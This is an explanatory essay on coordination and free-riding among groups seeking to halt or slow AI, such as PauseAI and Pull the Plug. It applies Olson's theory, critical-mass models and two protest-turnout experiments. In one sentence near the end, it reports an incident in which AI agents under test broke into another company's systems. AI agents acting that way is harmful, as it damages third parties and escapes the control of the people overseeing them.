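# Coordination and free-riding among groups that seek to halt or slow a technology

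## The groups, their demands and the public good they seek

Campaigns to halt or slow a technology usually involve several independent groups that want roughly the same result, and none can give orders to the rest. Economists and political scientists treat this as a collective action problem, in which many actors would gain from an outcome and each must decide how much of the work to do. Restraint here means a halt, pause, ban or slowdown of a technology's development or use. A group is an independent organisation with its own leaders, money and aims, and its supporters are the individuals who back it.

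In late 2026, two groups called separate marches in London, two weeks apart, over different concerns about AI. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that hundreds of people marched from near the BBC's offices to Downing Street on Saturday 21 November, with placards such as "AI is an extinction threat". Pause AI UK, the organiser, wants to halt development of frontier AI, the most capable models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training. Pull the Plug, a newer group, was due to lead its own march from the BBC's building in Portland Place on 5 December. Its call, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, is about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, and does not mention extinction.

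Both groups want the government to rein in the AI companies. No committee decides what each group, donor or charity should contribute. Each group has to choose whether to send supporters to the other's march and endorse the other's demands, or keep its money and volunteers for its own march. A donor who likes both marches can fund one and hope someone else funds the other. An environmental charity in Scotland can send nobody and still get slower AI if the marchers win.

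The groups' numbers are still small and somewhat uncertain. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak also reports hundreds of people at the November march, while Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*, relying on a correspondent of the Russian news agency TASS, gives about 1,000. If the higher figure is right, the march was roughly three times the size of the one held in February by Pause AI UK, Pull the Plug and others, where PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people. If the lower figure is right, turnout may hardly have grown. Both figures are far above the two participants at the first Pause AI UK protest in 2023, which Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. Foot also wrote in September 2026 that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that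 AI could kill everyone. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports 681 people volunteering for PauseAI in the week of that warning. Signing up takes much less time than marching, so it is unsurprising that far more people did it.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public good | A benefit from which nobody can shut anyone out, and which one person's enjoyment does not use up | Cleaner air over a city: the driver who kept his old car breathes it too |
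| Free-riding | Enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others | A group skips the march and still gets the pause if the marchers win one |
| Coordination failure | A bad joint outcome among actors who want the same thing but do not match their actions | Two groups would both gain from one big march, and they call two small ones |
| Coalition | Groups that pool some work for a common aim and stay separate organisations | Pause AI UK and Pull the Plug organising the February march |
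| Frame | An account of what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done | "AI may kill us, the companies are racing, and governments must stop them" |

Free-riding and coordination failure can look the same to an observer, since both end in a small crowd, but they need different remedies. Suppose two groups can each bring 400 people, and newspapers will cover a crowd of 800 but ignore one of 400. If the groups march on different Saturdays, neither gets coverage, even though both turned out. They can solve this by agreeing on a date over the phone. If 400 people were enough for coverage, each group would do best by staying at home while the other marched. A phone call wouldn't help much then, because each group would have a reason to tell the other to go.

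The two London dates aren't clearly a case of either. Marches about extinction and surveillance may draw different people, and holding them on separate days can bring two days of news coverage.

### The AI groups in late 2026

PauseAI is the largest of the protest organisations. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), and by October 2026 it was a confederation of groups in 17 countries. In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI demands a global halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It sees two ways to achieve a halt. One is an international treaty that a few countries would start and others would join. The other is a pause in the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC makes them and ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses, so PauseAI argues that if any one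 of these firms paused, the whole industry would have to. PauseAI campaigns by conventional means, through permitted protests, meetings with politicians, leaflets and videos.

PauseAI US, a Berkeley organisation led by Holly Elmore, is separate from PauseAI but has a similar aim. It demonstrates on Capitol Hill and meets members of Congress, and it rules out breaking the law. That rule led to a split with Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted civil disobedience. Elmore told Goldman that she had thrown them out, and in 2024 they launched Stop AI, which asks for an end to the race rather than a pause. Stop AI protests at the San Francisco headquarters of the AI companies, and UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens its approach to that of Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group known for blocking roads. Both founders have since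 left; Stop AI says it removed them in 2025.

Reichstadter also staged a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In December 2026, Pho found another hunger striker there, a 22-year-old on his tenth day without food (*From hunger strikes to human barricades*, 2026). Anyone can start such a protest without asking any of the groups, and all of them may have to answer questions about it.

Pull the Plug was founded at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and launched in January 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva. One of its two founders, Frieda Lurken, had earlier co-founded Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug asks for legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary members of the public would decide how companies may develop AI. The group had about 300 members in October. It takes mild direct action, such as unfurling a banner at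 an industry dinner where a senior Nvidia executive was speaking, and describes itself as non-violent in its *Let People Control AI*.

Other organisations do most of their work without street protests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, is now PauseAI's largest single funder, and its open letter of March 2023 inspired PauseAI's name. ControlAI campaigned in London before the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. In a poll it ran with the pollster YouGov, 60 per cent of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). Descriptions of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) differ. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* says it works on mathematical approaches to safe AI, while Gage, in *AI Factions*, a guide to the American politics of AI, sums up its position as "shut it all down". The second description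 fits better with the book that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has since written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Opponents of data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, are the most numerous and the least centralised. More than 100 groups took part in two days of European protests in November 2026, according to Gândul's *Un centru de date AI aflat în construcție în Amsterdam*, and they asked for a delay or an end to new building. Local branches of Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth belong to the coalition behind the campaign. When activists climbed the fence of a Microsoft site in Amsterdam, the coalition said it had neither instigated nor promoted the action. Many of these people have no particular view on superintelligence. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a hundred-year-old charity, used to campaign mostly on green-belt land. Its list of supporters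 grew from 400 to 4,000 as developers planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland.

### Restraint as a public good

Suppose a treaty stops companies from training larger AI models for five years and, as the groups claim, this makes a catastrophe less likely. The lower risk would benefit everyone, including people who never campaigned for the treaty and an engineer at OpenAI who thought it was foolish. Nobody could limit the benefit to paying members, and one person's safety wouldn't reduce another's. A benefit with these two properties is called a public good, whether or not the pause is wise. People who expect AI to speed up medicine would have to live with the pause too, and for them it would be a public bad. The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups will often fail to contribute to public goods, even when all their members want them.

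People do manage to win public parks and pay rises for whole workforces, which have the same structure, but restraint is harder in some respects. People can see a park or a pay rise, whereas the benefit of restraint is a disaster that doesn't happen. In an invented example, 10 of 100 possible futures end in catastrophe without a pause, and 5 do with one. Of the 95 futures that avoid catastrophe after a pause, 90 would have avoided it anyway. Someone living in one of those 95 could put the chance that the pause had saved them at 5 in 95, or about 5 per cent, and couldn't check whether it had. A group that did save everyone would therefore have trouble proving it to a donor, and several groups together would have even more trouble working out whose effort had mattered.

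The benefit may also come all at once or not at all. Half the money for a park will buy a smaller park, but a pause that binds three of the four leading companies might achieve very little if the fourth carries on. The same can hold for the campaign itself. If it takes 100 units of pressure to get governments to negotiate, ten groups that each supply 9 units will fall short and get no treaty. An extra unit helps only if it brings the total up to the threshold, so each group's willingness to contribute depends heavily on what it thinks the others will do. This applies much more to a global ban than to a slowdown, where a few months' delay could be worth something by itself. If PauseAI is right about the chip supply chain, restricting a single company there would be enough to reach the threshold.

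Unlike most campaigns for a park, campaigns to halt or slow AI face organised opponents. Workers who want a pay rise also face a rich employer, but the employer needs them, whereas AI companies don't need the protesters. According to Gage, industry political committees and non-profits had raised more than $185 million for the 2026 American elections. Four people and one company supplied 99 per cent of the $75.8 million that one of the largest, Leading the Future, had disclosed. Free-riding is barely an issue among so few donors, because each can see what the others gave and a gift of $12.5 million or $25 million makes a difference on its own.

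The importance of industry money is easy to overstate. The side that wants tighter rules has a large donor of its own, Anthropic, which gave $20 million to one political organisation. In a New York congressional primary, committees on that side spent $21.3 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote a state AI safety law, while an industry committee spent $8.2 million opposing him. He lost by 39 per cent to 35.

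Fights over data centres are closer to the park example, because each success keeps one site free of a building. Gage cites a count of 75 American projects, worth $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, although some of the delayed ones will presumably be built eventually. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, thinks physical buildings help because they give people something concrete to protest against. That's plausible, but people who live next to a building site also have a private reason to protest.

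The groups may not all be seeking the same public good. A treaty that halted the training of new models but left today's models in use would give PauseAI most of what it wants and give nothing to an illustrator who marched about copyright. If Scotland refused every data centre, developers could build in another country, which would satisfy the rural charity but not PauseAI. If a binding citizens' assembly voted to let AI development continue, Pull the Plug would have won its demand for an assembly, but PauseAI would have lost. The February coalition avoided choosing between these two goals. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that it demanded both binding assemblies and a global pause on frontier research. The groups do share an interest in anything that gives governments more control over the companies. Beyond that, the theory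 of public goods applies to only some of the groups at a time, depending on the measure.

### Two levels of collective action

People also use "coordination" for a different problem, the race among the companies and countries that build AI. PauseAI's organising director was talking about this race when she told the February crowd that nations could choose coordination over competition.

The race is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a company earns 10 if it carries on while its rivals pause, 6 if everyone pauses, 3 if everyone races and 0 if it pauses alone. Each company earns more by racing whatever its rivals do, so they all race and get 3 when they could have had 6. In February, PauseAI tried to avoid this outcome by asking chief executives to say that they would support a pause if every other player paused at the same time, with independent auditors checking each company and country. If the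 auditing works, no company can race while its rivals pause or be left pausing alone, so the companies are choosing between 6 and 3.

A group campaigning for restraint saves some money and effort if it leaves the protesting to others, but it doesn't pull ahead of them the way a company pulls ahead of a rival that has paused. Governments can impose a pause on companies by law, and a treaty can bind governments, at least on paper. Two campaign groups could sign a contract with each other, but it seems unlikely that either would let a court decide whether it had protested enough.

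Even if the groups worked together perfectly, the companies might keep racing. The companies could also change course for reasons that have little to do with the groups. Texas Public Radio, for example, traces the September 2026 calls for a slowdown by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other chief executives to a researcher's resignation and the argument that followed it. Years of protest may or may not have contributed to those calls.

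### Older movements

The AI protest groups are less than four years old, which is too short a time to see how alliances among them age. Older movements against a technology supply most of the evidence on that:

- Nuclear weapons: campaigns for disarmament in Britain and for a "freeze" on new weapons in the United States, and later an international coalition for a treaty banning them.
- Nuclear power: local alliances in the United States and Western Europe that fought individual plants, sometimes by occupying the site.
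- Genetically modified crops: environmental, farming and consumer groups that opposed field trials and imports, with most success in Europe.
- Landmines: the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that worked with sympathetic governments towards the treaty of 1997.

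## Free-riding by individual supporters

Before Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), social scientists mostly assumed that people who shared an interest would act on it together, according to *Formal Models of Collective Action* (Oliver 1993). When people failed to act, scholars concluded that they had no common interest, or that they were apathetic, poor or badly organised. Olson thought it was normal for people to do nothing about a goal they shared, and that the cases where they did act needed explaining.

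His argument has three premises:

1. Supporters weigh their own costs and benefits when they decide whether to take part.
2. One person's contribution changes the outcome very little.
3. Nobody can shut out of the benefit a person who stayed at home.

If all three conditions hold, a supporter who stays at home avoids the whole burden of taking part and loses almost nothing. Olson compared her to a shopper who would like prices to stop rising. The shopper doesn't spend less to hold prices down, because his own spending has no noticeable effect on them, and he gains anyway if other people hold them down. Olson concluded that a large group will act together only if its members have a selective incentive, his term for a reward that goes only to those who contribute or a penalty that falls only on those who don't. For example, a union might give strike pay only to members who join the picket line.

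Olson had long-lived unions, lobbies and interest groups in mind. Fireman and Gamson (1977), in *Utilitarian Logic in the Resource Mobilization Perspective*, point out that he didn't mean to explain more drastic or short-lived protest. It was mainly later sociologists who applied his argument to protest movements.

### A march with 100,000 supporters

Suppose 100,000 people want a technology halted, and success would be worth $1,000 to each of them. Going to one march costs each person $20 in fares and lost time, and each person who attends raises the chance of success by one in a million.

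- To the attender, going is worth $1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $0.001, a tenth of a cent.
- To the whole group, her going is worth 100,000 × $0.001 = $100.

She would spend $20 to gain a tenth of a cent, so on Olson's premises she stays at home, even though the group loses $100 as a result. If all 100,000 people went, the chance of success would rise by 10 percentage points, which is worth $100 to each of them. Each would be $80 better off than if nobody had gone, but any one of them would do better still by staying at home while the rest went. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 100,000 players, and theorists have treated Olson's problem that way since Russell Hardin's 1971 analysis. According to Oliver, others have argued that it is instead a coordination game, in which people would go if they could count on the rest to go.

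The result holds even if the numbers change a lot. A supporter who valued success at $1 million would still get an expected benefit of only $1 for her $20. She would need to value success at $20 million to break even. Someone convinced that a technology will kill her and her children might value it that highly, so Olson's conclusion is less secure for a campaign about extinction than for one about food labels. But one in a million may also overstate how much attending one march raises the chance of success. At one in a hundred million, the break-even value is $2 billion.

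### Supporters who count everyone's benefit

The first premise is the easiest to doubt, since many people care what happens to others. If a supporter values a dollar to any other supporter as much as a dollar to herself, going is worth $100 to her and costs $20, so she goes. She would still go if she valued other people's dollars at only 20 cents each.

A larger group gives her a stronger reason to attend. If a million people each stood to gain $1,000, and her attendance still raised the chance of success by one in a million, it would be worth an expected $1,000 to the group. She would then attend even if she valued a dollar for someone else at little more than 2 cents. Olson expected large groups to do worse than small ones, but the reverse can be true when supporters value other people's gains.

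In November 2026, all three marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* spoke of a danger to humanity, and none mentioned any personal benefit from marching. That's weak evidence of unselfish motives, because people usually give reporters their more respectable reasons. The surveys in Oliver's review are better evidence. They covered, among others, opponents of cruise missiles and of nuclear weapons, and people concerned about radiation from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. People with stronger feelings about the issue were considerably more likely to take part. On the selfish account, strength of feeling should hardly matter, since raising the value of success from $1,000 to $10,000 only raises the return on a $20 march from a tenth of a cent to one cent. However, the surveys' attitude scales did not always separate active members from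 token ones.

So Olson's conclusion fails for a supporter who counts everyone's benefit. But she may still stay home if she expects a crowd so big that one more person would raise the chance of success by only one in ten million. Her going would then be worth $10 to everyone put together and still cost $20. She cares as much as before, but given what she expects, she is right not to go.

A supporter who skips a protest because she expects enough others to attend is also free-riding, but making her more generous wouldn't change her mind. Her absence does no harm if the crowd turns up. If all 100,000 supporters read the same optimistic forecast and reason as she does, nobody turns up, even if they are all altruists.

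### Selective incentives and solidarity

Olson's remedy was to reward the people who march. Suppose the organisers pay the $20 for each of 10,000 marchers. Someone has to give the organisers $200,000, and that money helps everyone who wants the technology halted, including people who gave nothing. A donor's $20 buys one more attendance, which is worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she faces the same choice as the marcher. Oliver concludes that selective incentives like these can't logically solve the problem, because people who never pay for public goods won't pay for the rewards either.

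Some rewards for joining a protest cost almost nothing to provide. Friends who march together enjoy the day, and they may think less of a friend who stayed home. But they are unlikely to think less of someone for missing a march they don't believe in themselves, so this pressure works mainly among people who already care about the cause.

Fireman and Gamson take Olson's premises further than he did. If people are as selfish as the premises assume, it doesn't matter whether they want the public good. Organisers should look for people who want a private reward for joining, such as a free lunch, and advertise that reward. They would probably still fail to attract them, because businesses, social clubs and even the mafia can offer better rewards when they don't also have to pay for a public good. The early trade unions were in this position. Employers could sack union members, promote loyal workers,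 hire thugs and often call on the government for help, while a struggling union had much less to offer. Some unions succeeded anyway, which is a problem for Olson's theory because he had used unions as evidence for it.

Fireman and Gamson emphasise solidarity instead of rewards. On their account, organisers succeed by building loyalty, making people aware of what they have in common and creating openings for them to act. People then ask whether the group can win, and pay less attention to whether their own presence will matter. In the example above, a supporter who considers only her own attendance sees a benefit of a tenth of a cent, but if she considers what happens when everyone like her goes, she sees a benefit of $100 each at a cost of $20.

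I doubt that solidarity alone could predict the size of a crowd, because people can feel loyal to a movement and still stay home. A defender of Olson could also count pride and guilt as selective incentives, since only those who go feel the pride and only those who stay away feel the guilt. But this risks making the theory impossible to disprove, because it could explain any turnout by saying that those who went valued going. Oliver reports Karl-Dieter Opp's view that this problem is avoidable because surveys can measure such attitudes reliably. For example, if people who say they would feel guilty about staying away attend no more often than others, guilt doesn't explain turnout.

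The third premise, that nobody can be excluded, holds well for a halt, but people can be excluded from some of the other benefits of winning. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reviews economic models in which those who took part in a revolution get a privileged position afterwards, or simply the satisfaction of having been there. That satisfaction is a selective incentive that nobody has to fund. It is presumably greater after a large, successful protest than after a small, failed one, so it gives people a reason to join protests they expect to be large.

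### Critical mass

The sociologist Pamela Oliver thinks the whole field agrees with Olson that self-interested people with no connection to each other won't make small contributions to something expensive when no single contribution makes a detectable difference. The dispute is over how common that situation is. People often know each other and can coordinate, and a few of them can sometimes supply the public good through large contributions, for example by lobbying Congress. Oliver and another sociologist, Gerald Marwell, developed this into a theory of the critical mass, the minority who are more committed or have more resources than the rest and who contribute first.

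The theory also changes the argument about group size. Olson nearly defined a large group as one in which nobody notices a single contribution, though he claimed in a footnote that this was a fact about large groups, not a definition. Oliver answers that the effect of size depends on the good. If members divide the benefit, as they would a cash prize, a larger group leaves less for each. If a good costs the same however many people enjoy it, extra members don't reduce anyone's benefit, and they make the group more likely to include someone who will contribute an unusual amount. Suppose one supporter in 10,000 would give up a career for the cause. A group of 5,000 probably has no such person, while a group of 100,000 has about ten. Joseph Miller seems to be one of these people. According to Formosa Deportiva, he suspended his doctoral studies at Oxford to run PauseAI's British branch.

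Organisers have far more effect than one marcher, but a selfish supporter still has little reason to organise. An organiser who brings 300 people besides herself to the march raises the chance of success by 301 in a million. That increase is worth about $30,000 to the group but only 30 cents to her. Unless one member's own stake is large enough to justify the expense of organising, as can happen in a small group, a critical mass needs people who care about others or who like organising.

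The role of the critical mass depends on the production function, the relation between how much people contribute and how much of the public good is produced. Each contribution adds less than the one before in a decelerating function, and more in an accelerating one. The table uses the same 100,000 supporters, who each value success at $1,000, and shows two invented marches that end up with the same chance of success.

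| Marchers | Decelerating: chance of success | Each is worth to the group | Accelerating: chance of success | Each is worth to the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 10,000 | rises from 0 to 3% | $300 | rises from 0 to 0.1% | $10 |
| Second 10,000 | rises from 3 to 4% | $100 | rises from 0.1 to 1.1% | $100 |
| Third 10,000 | rises from 4 to 4.1% | $10 | rises from 1.1 to 4.1% | $300 |

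If supporters count everyone's benefit and pay $20 to attend, a march with the decelerating function is easy to start, because each of the first 10,000 people adds $300. It stalls at 20,000, because the next person adds only $10. Each supporter wants to go if she expects a small crowd and to stay at home if she expects a large one. Economists call decisions strategic substitutes when each person does less if she expects others to do more.

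With the accelerating function, nobody wants to be among the first to join, because each of the first 10,000 marchers spends $20 to add $10. If everyone reasons this way, the march never happens. Someone who expects 20,000 others to march will gladly join, because she adds $300. These decisions are strategic complements, meaning that each person does more when she expects others to do more. The critical mass therefore has to accept an early loss of $10 each, or $100,000 altogether, before others want to join. The group still comes out well ahead, since 30,000 marchers together spend $600,000 and add $4.1 million. People who live near the route and can attend for $5 wouldn't make a loss even if they joined early.

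Real marches may combine both patterns, with each additional marcher adding more than the last while the crowd is too small to be noticed, and less than the last once everyone has noticed it. News of a growing crowd could then encourage a supporter to join while the crowd is small but discourage the same supporter once it is large.

### Two experiments on protest turnout

It is hard to tell from watching crowds whether protesters treat each other's attendance as a substitute for their own or a complement to it, because someone who expects a large crowd may also have friends who are going or be keener on the cause. Cantoni and colleagues addressed this by changing people's expectations of turnout at random before a real march.

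A week before Hong Kong's pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016, researchers asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to march and how many of the other students they thought were planning to. They paid a small amount for accurate guesses. About 17 per cent of the students planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students this figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. The final sample was 1,234 students.

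Compared with students who were not told the 17 per cent figure, those who heard it after guessing too low expected about 4.5 percentage points more of their fellow students to turn out, and those who heard it after guessing too high expected about 9.5 points fewer. Their own attendance moved in the opposite direction, falling by 2.1 points in the first group and rising by 6.4 points in the second. Across both groups, each extra point of expected turnout reduced a student's own chance of marching by about 0.55 points, which means that the students' decisions were strategic substitutes.

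Only 3 per cent of the sample marched, though, so the result depends on very few people. The published percentages work out as follows:

| Guess about the others' plans | Marched, not told the figure | Marched, told the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 | 8 of 585 |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 | 18 of 248 |

The top row is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The bottom row is much stronger statistically, but its size depends on a comparison group in which only one student marched. If four had marched, the effect would have been 3.7 points instead of 6.4. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

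There are good reasons to trust the direction of the effect. Students who heard that marching was more popular than they had thought would have been more likely to say they had gone if they had wanted to please the researchers, and more likely to go if they had taken the figure as a sign that the movement was a good one. Either would have made students' decisions look like complements, which is the opposite of free-riding. Attendance was self-reported, but the students were open about sensitive opinions, such as support for Hong Kong's independence, and seemed to hide only their support for violence.

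Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the substitution, with some evidence for each:

- A large turnout was a public good, so students could leave it to others. More public-spirited students were likelier to march.
- Students thought that a larger protest was more likely to succeed and also more likely to bring a violent crackdown, and fear of the crackdown may have weighed more.
- Marching in a small crowd shows more commitment than marching in a big one. Students who went after hearing that the march would be smaller than they had thought had friends with more extreme views than other marchers did.

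A crackdown is unlikely at a permitted march in London, but the other two reasons could still apply. The researchers expect substitution mostly in long-running movements under governments that protect the right to protest. Complementarity may dominate in a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or be crushed. Campaigns against a technology in democratic countries look more like the long-running kind. The researchers also warn that the effect could change sign at a different level of turnout, even for the same protest, so the result from Hong Kong, where 26,000 people turned out, may not hold for a crowd of 300.

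*Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) reports a similar experiment in Germany, on a protest much closer to the subject of technology and risk. It studied the climate strike of 20 September 2019 in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne. Young people had led the earlier strikes, and this was the first to which the organisers explicitly invited adults of all ages. A market research company recruited people aged 18 to 69 from its online panels, and 1,510 completed all three surveys. They guessed what share of the respondents would attend, received information that the researchers varied at random, guessed again, and reported in December whether they had gone.

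The researchers used a standard model of a yes-or-no decision:

Pr(attend) = Φ(α + β × b + other characteristics)

Here *b* is the share of others whom a person expects to attend, and Φ turns the total in brackets into a probability between 0 and 1. The decisions are complements if β is positive and substitutes if it is negative. The estimated β was negative, and in the 2021 preprint one extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered the average person's own chance of attending by 0.67 points.

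This estimate rests on more protesters than the Hong Kong one, since 11 per cent of the sample, or about 166 people, said they had attended in their own city. It also has weaknesses. Respondents were recalling a protest from about eleven weeks earlier, and the researchers counted the 3 per cent who attended a strike somewhere else as not attending. Most respondents were also new to these strikes, so their expectations were easier to shift than those of experienced activists would be. The two estimates are still very similar, even though they cover different countries, causes and age groups.

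Other research seems to conflict with these findings. Cantoni and colleagues cite a study of Chilean student protests in which people became more likely to take part when their peers did, and studies in which an online social network in Russia and mobile phones in Africa raised turnout. They object that these studies combine several effects, because people also use friends and phones to learn when and where to meet. The results may still be compatible. The German and Hong Kong experiments changed how many people, most of them strangers, participants expected to turn out, and someone who would march because a friend is going might well stay home if they expect a large crowd of strangers.

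Substitution on this scale would make a surge in turnout smaller but not prevent it. Suppose alarming news would bring out an extra 10 of every 100 supporters if nobody changed their guess about how many others would attend. If people correctly foresee the larger crowd, and each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowers actual turnout by 0.67 points, the rise *x* has to satisfy *x* = 10 − 0.67*x*, which gives about 6. If the decisions were complements instead, with each expected point adding half a point, the equation would be *x* = 10 + 0.5*x* and the rise would be 20.

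### Announcing the expected turnout

Organisers often say that a march will be huge. If the experiments are a guide, this could discourage some supporters who would have come to increase the turnout.

In both experiments, people also overestimated how many others would take part. The German respondents guessed on average that 25 per cent of the sample would attend, more than twice the share that did. In Hong Kong, the students' final guesses averaged 14.5 per cent for their fellow students, but 3 per cent marched. They expected about 143,000 marchers in total, and 26,000 came. A few days before the march, a newspaper had reported that the organisers expected 100,000. The small crowd can't be blamed on that forecast, because the bookseller due to lead the march, who had been detained by mainland China, pulled out that morning, fearing for his safety. Still, anyone who stayed at home because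 they thought 100,000 others would march was mistaken about the turnout.

The invitation to the London march of February 2026 was milder, saying that PauseAI expected the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. This was accurate and didn't commit PauseAI to much. Transformer reports an estimated 300 people at the march's peak, and gives Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. Readers who knew how small the earlier protests had been could therefore take "largest ever" as a promise of progress without concluding that one more person would be superfluous, though other readers might have pictured tens of thousands.

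I think it is better to give the real numbers and say what a larger turnout would achieve, for example that 300 people came last time and that it would take 1,000 to get on the evening news. This corrects the overestimate and shows supporters that each additional person would make a relatively large difference. Deliberately understating the forecast would be dishonest, and it could backfire if supporters decided that the march was hopeless. An announcement also reaches journalists, politicians and opponents, and neither experiment measured how they respond.

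A group could test whether telling supporters last year's attendance affects turnout by including the figure in a random half of the invitations to its mailing list and comparing turnout between the two halves. Each half would need about 700 people to give a good chance of detecting a rise in attendance from 10 to 15 per cent.

### PauseAI's volunteers in August and September 2026

PauseAI's recent growth shows how much people's willingness to join can change within weeks. Volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. They then jumped to 681, nearly 14 times the rate before the incident, in the week when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and gave his warning. srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian news item, credits these figures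 to a Guardian report, and a longer account in Formosa Deportiva gives the same numbers. Both also mention a fourfold jump in sign-ups, presumably an average over a longer period.

The timing makes it very likely that the news contributed to the change. Miller noticed it while handing out leaflets outside Brixton underground station, where someone stopped to talk every few minutes. A bartender who had never taken direct action before gave the same two events as her reasons for joining Pull the Plug.

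How the news led people to sign up is much less clear. It may have convinced them that the danger was greater, or it may have made success seem more likely, as it did for Fournes, who said it gave him hope that "we could actually survive this situation". People who were already worried may have learned from press coverage that PauseAI existed. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin during the week of Coxon's warning, so some of the 681 may have signed up because of a protest rather than the news. PauseAI could help separate the two effects by comparing sign-ups in those three cities with sign-ups in places that had the same news but no protest, such as Munich or Lyon.

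The surge is some evidence against the idea that supporters are purely selfish. Even if the warning made success worth ten times as much to a supporter, her return on a $20 march would be one cent, too little to justify the time it takes to fill in a volunteer form. The surge provides little evidence about whether volunteers are substitutes or complements. Reading that hundreds of others had joined might have drawn some people in and convinced others that PauseAI could manage without them, and the weekly totals show only the net result.

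Many of the new volunteers may never come to a march. A week before the Hong Kong march, 17 per cent of the students planned to take part, and 3 per cent did. With the same ratio of marchers to planners, the 681 volunteers would supply about 120 people for an event.

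## Free-riding between organisations

A single group often makes a difference to a campaign, while a single supporter makes almost none. If the Future of Life Institute closed, most people campaigning on AI would soon notice. Groups are also few enough to know each other and see roughly what the others are doing. So Olson's argument that individuals stay at home because their own effort is too small to matter doesn't apply to groups. A group can still have a reason to hold back, because it has to fund and do its own work while every other group shares the benefit.

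### What groups produce for one another

In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, backed a campaign by video creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers between them. The creators asked their audiences to sign a call for a global slowdown. Viewers alarmed by the campaign may join PauseAI or give money to ControlAI, and the Center can't stop those groups from benefiting.

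Other groups' research is useful in the same way. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia told a technical researcher that the volunteers' meetings with politicians couldn't work without such research to point to. Any group that builds public support also makes every other group's briefings more effective. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising appeal from mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes recount that a member of the European Parliament agreed with PauseAI but said she couldn't act without public support.

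Relying on a court ruling that another group won is perhaps the purest case of free-riding between organisations. In 1971 opponents of a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland won a ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh environmental damage before it licensed a plant. Groups fighting other plants could rely on the ruling without having paid for the lawsuit. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight American states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to children also borrowed their approach from an earlier case between New Mexico and Meta.

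Contacts with legislators are only partly a public good. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation, about six members of Congress dropped in on a meeting he had arranged with one, according to a magazine interview that the blogger Zvi quotes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Any group can now approach those six, who already know the basics. But a group can keep a helpful aide's phone number to itself, and may want to if it competes with other groups for influence.

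### A campaign that one group will pay for

Suppose an advertising campaign is worth 10 to group A, 3 to group B and 2 to group C, and costs 6. A gains 4 by paying for all of it. B and C pay nothing, because they know A would rather pay than lose the campaign. B gains 3 and C gains 2.

Olson called a set of actors like these three a privileged group, meaning that at least one member gains enough from the public good to supply it alone. He also concluded that small members tend to exploit large ones. Here, A gets two-thirds of the benefit but pays the whole cost. "Exploit" is a strong word, since A is still better off than it would be without the campaign.

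If the campaign costs 12, no group will pay for it alone, although it is worth 15 to the three groups together. Payments of 8, 2.4 and 1.6 would split the cost in proportion to the benefits and leave every group better off. B and C can no longer leave the whole cost to A, because A won't pay more than 10 and they have to pay at least 2 between them. However, B may claim it can't afford to contribute in the hope that C will pay, and C may do the same. If both hold out for too long, the campaign that all three groups wanted won't happen.

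Most campaigns can also be longer or shorter. Suppose advertising costs 4 a week, and each extra week is worth less than the one before:

| Week | Worth to the large group | Worth to the small group | Worth to both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 5 |

On its own, the small group would buy one week. The large group buys two, and after that the small group buys none, because a third week costs 4 and is worth only 2 to it. The third week would be worth 5 to the two groups together, but neither will buy it. Free-riding therefore makes the campaign a week too short and leaves the large group paying for all of it. In 1966, Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser reported a similar pattern in NATO, where members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

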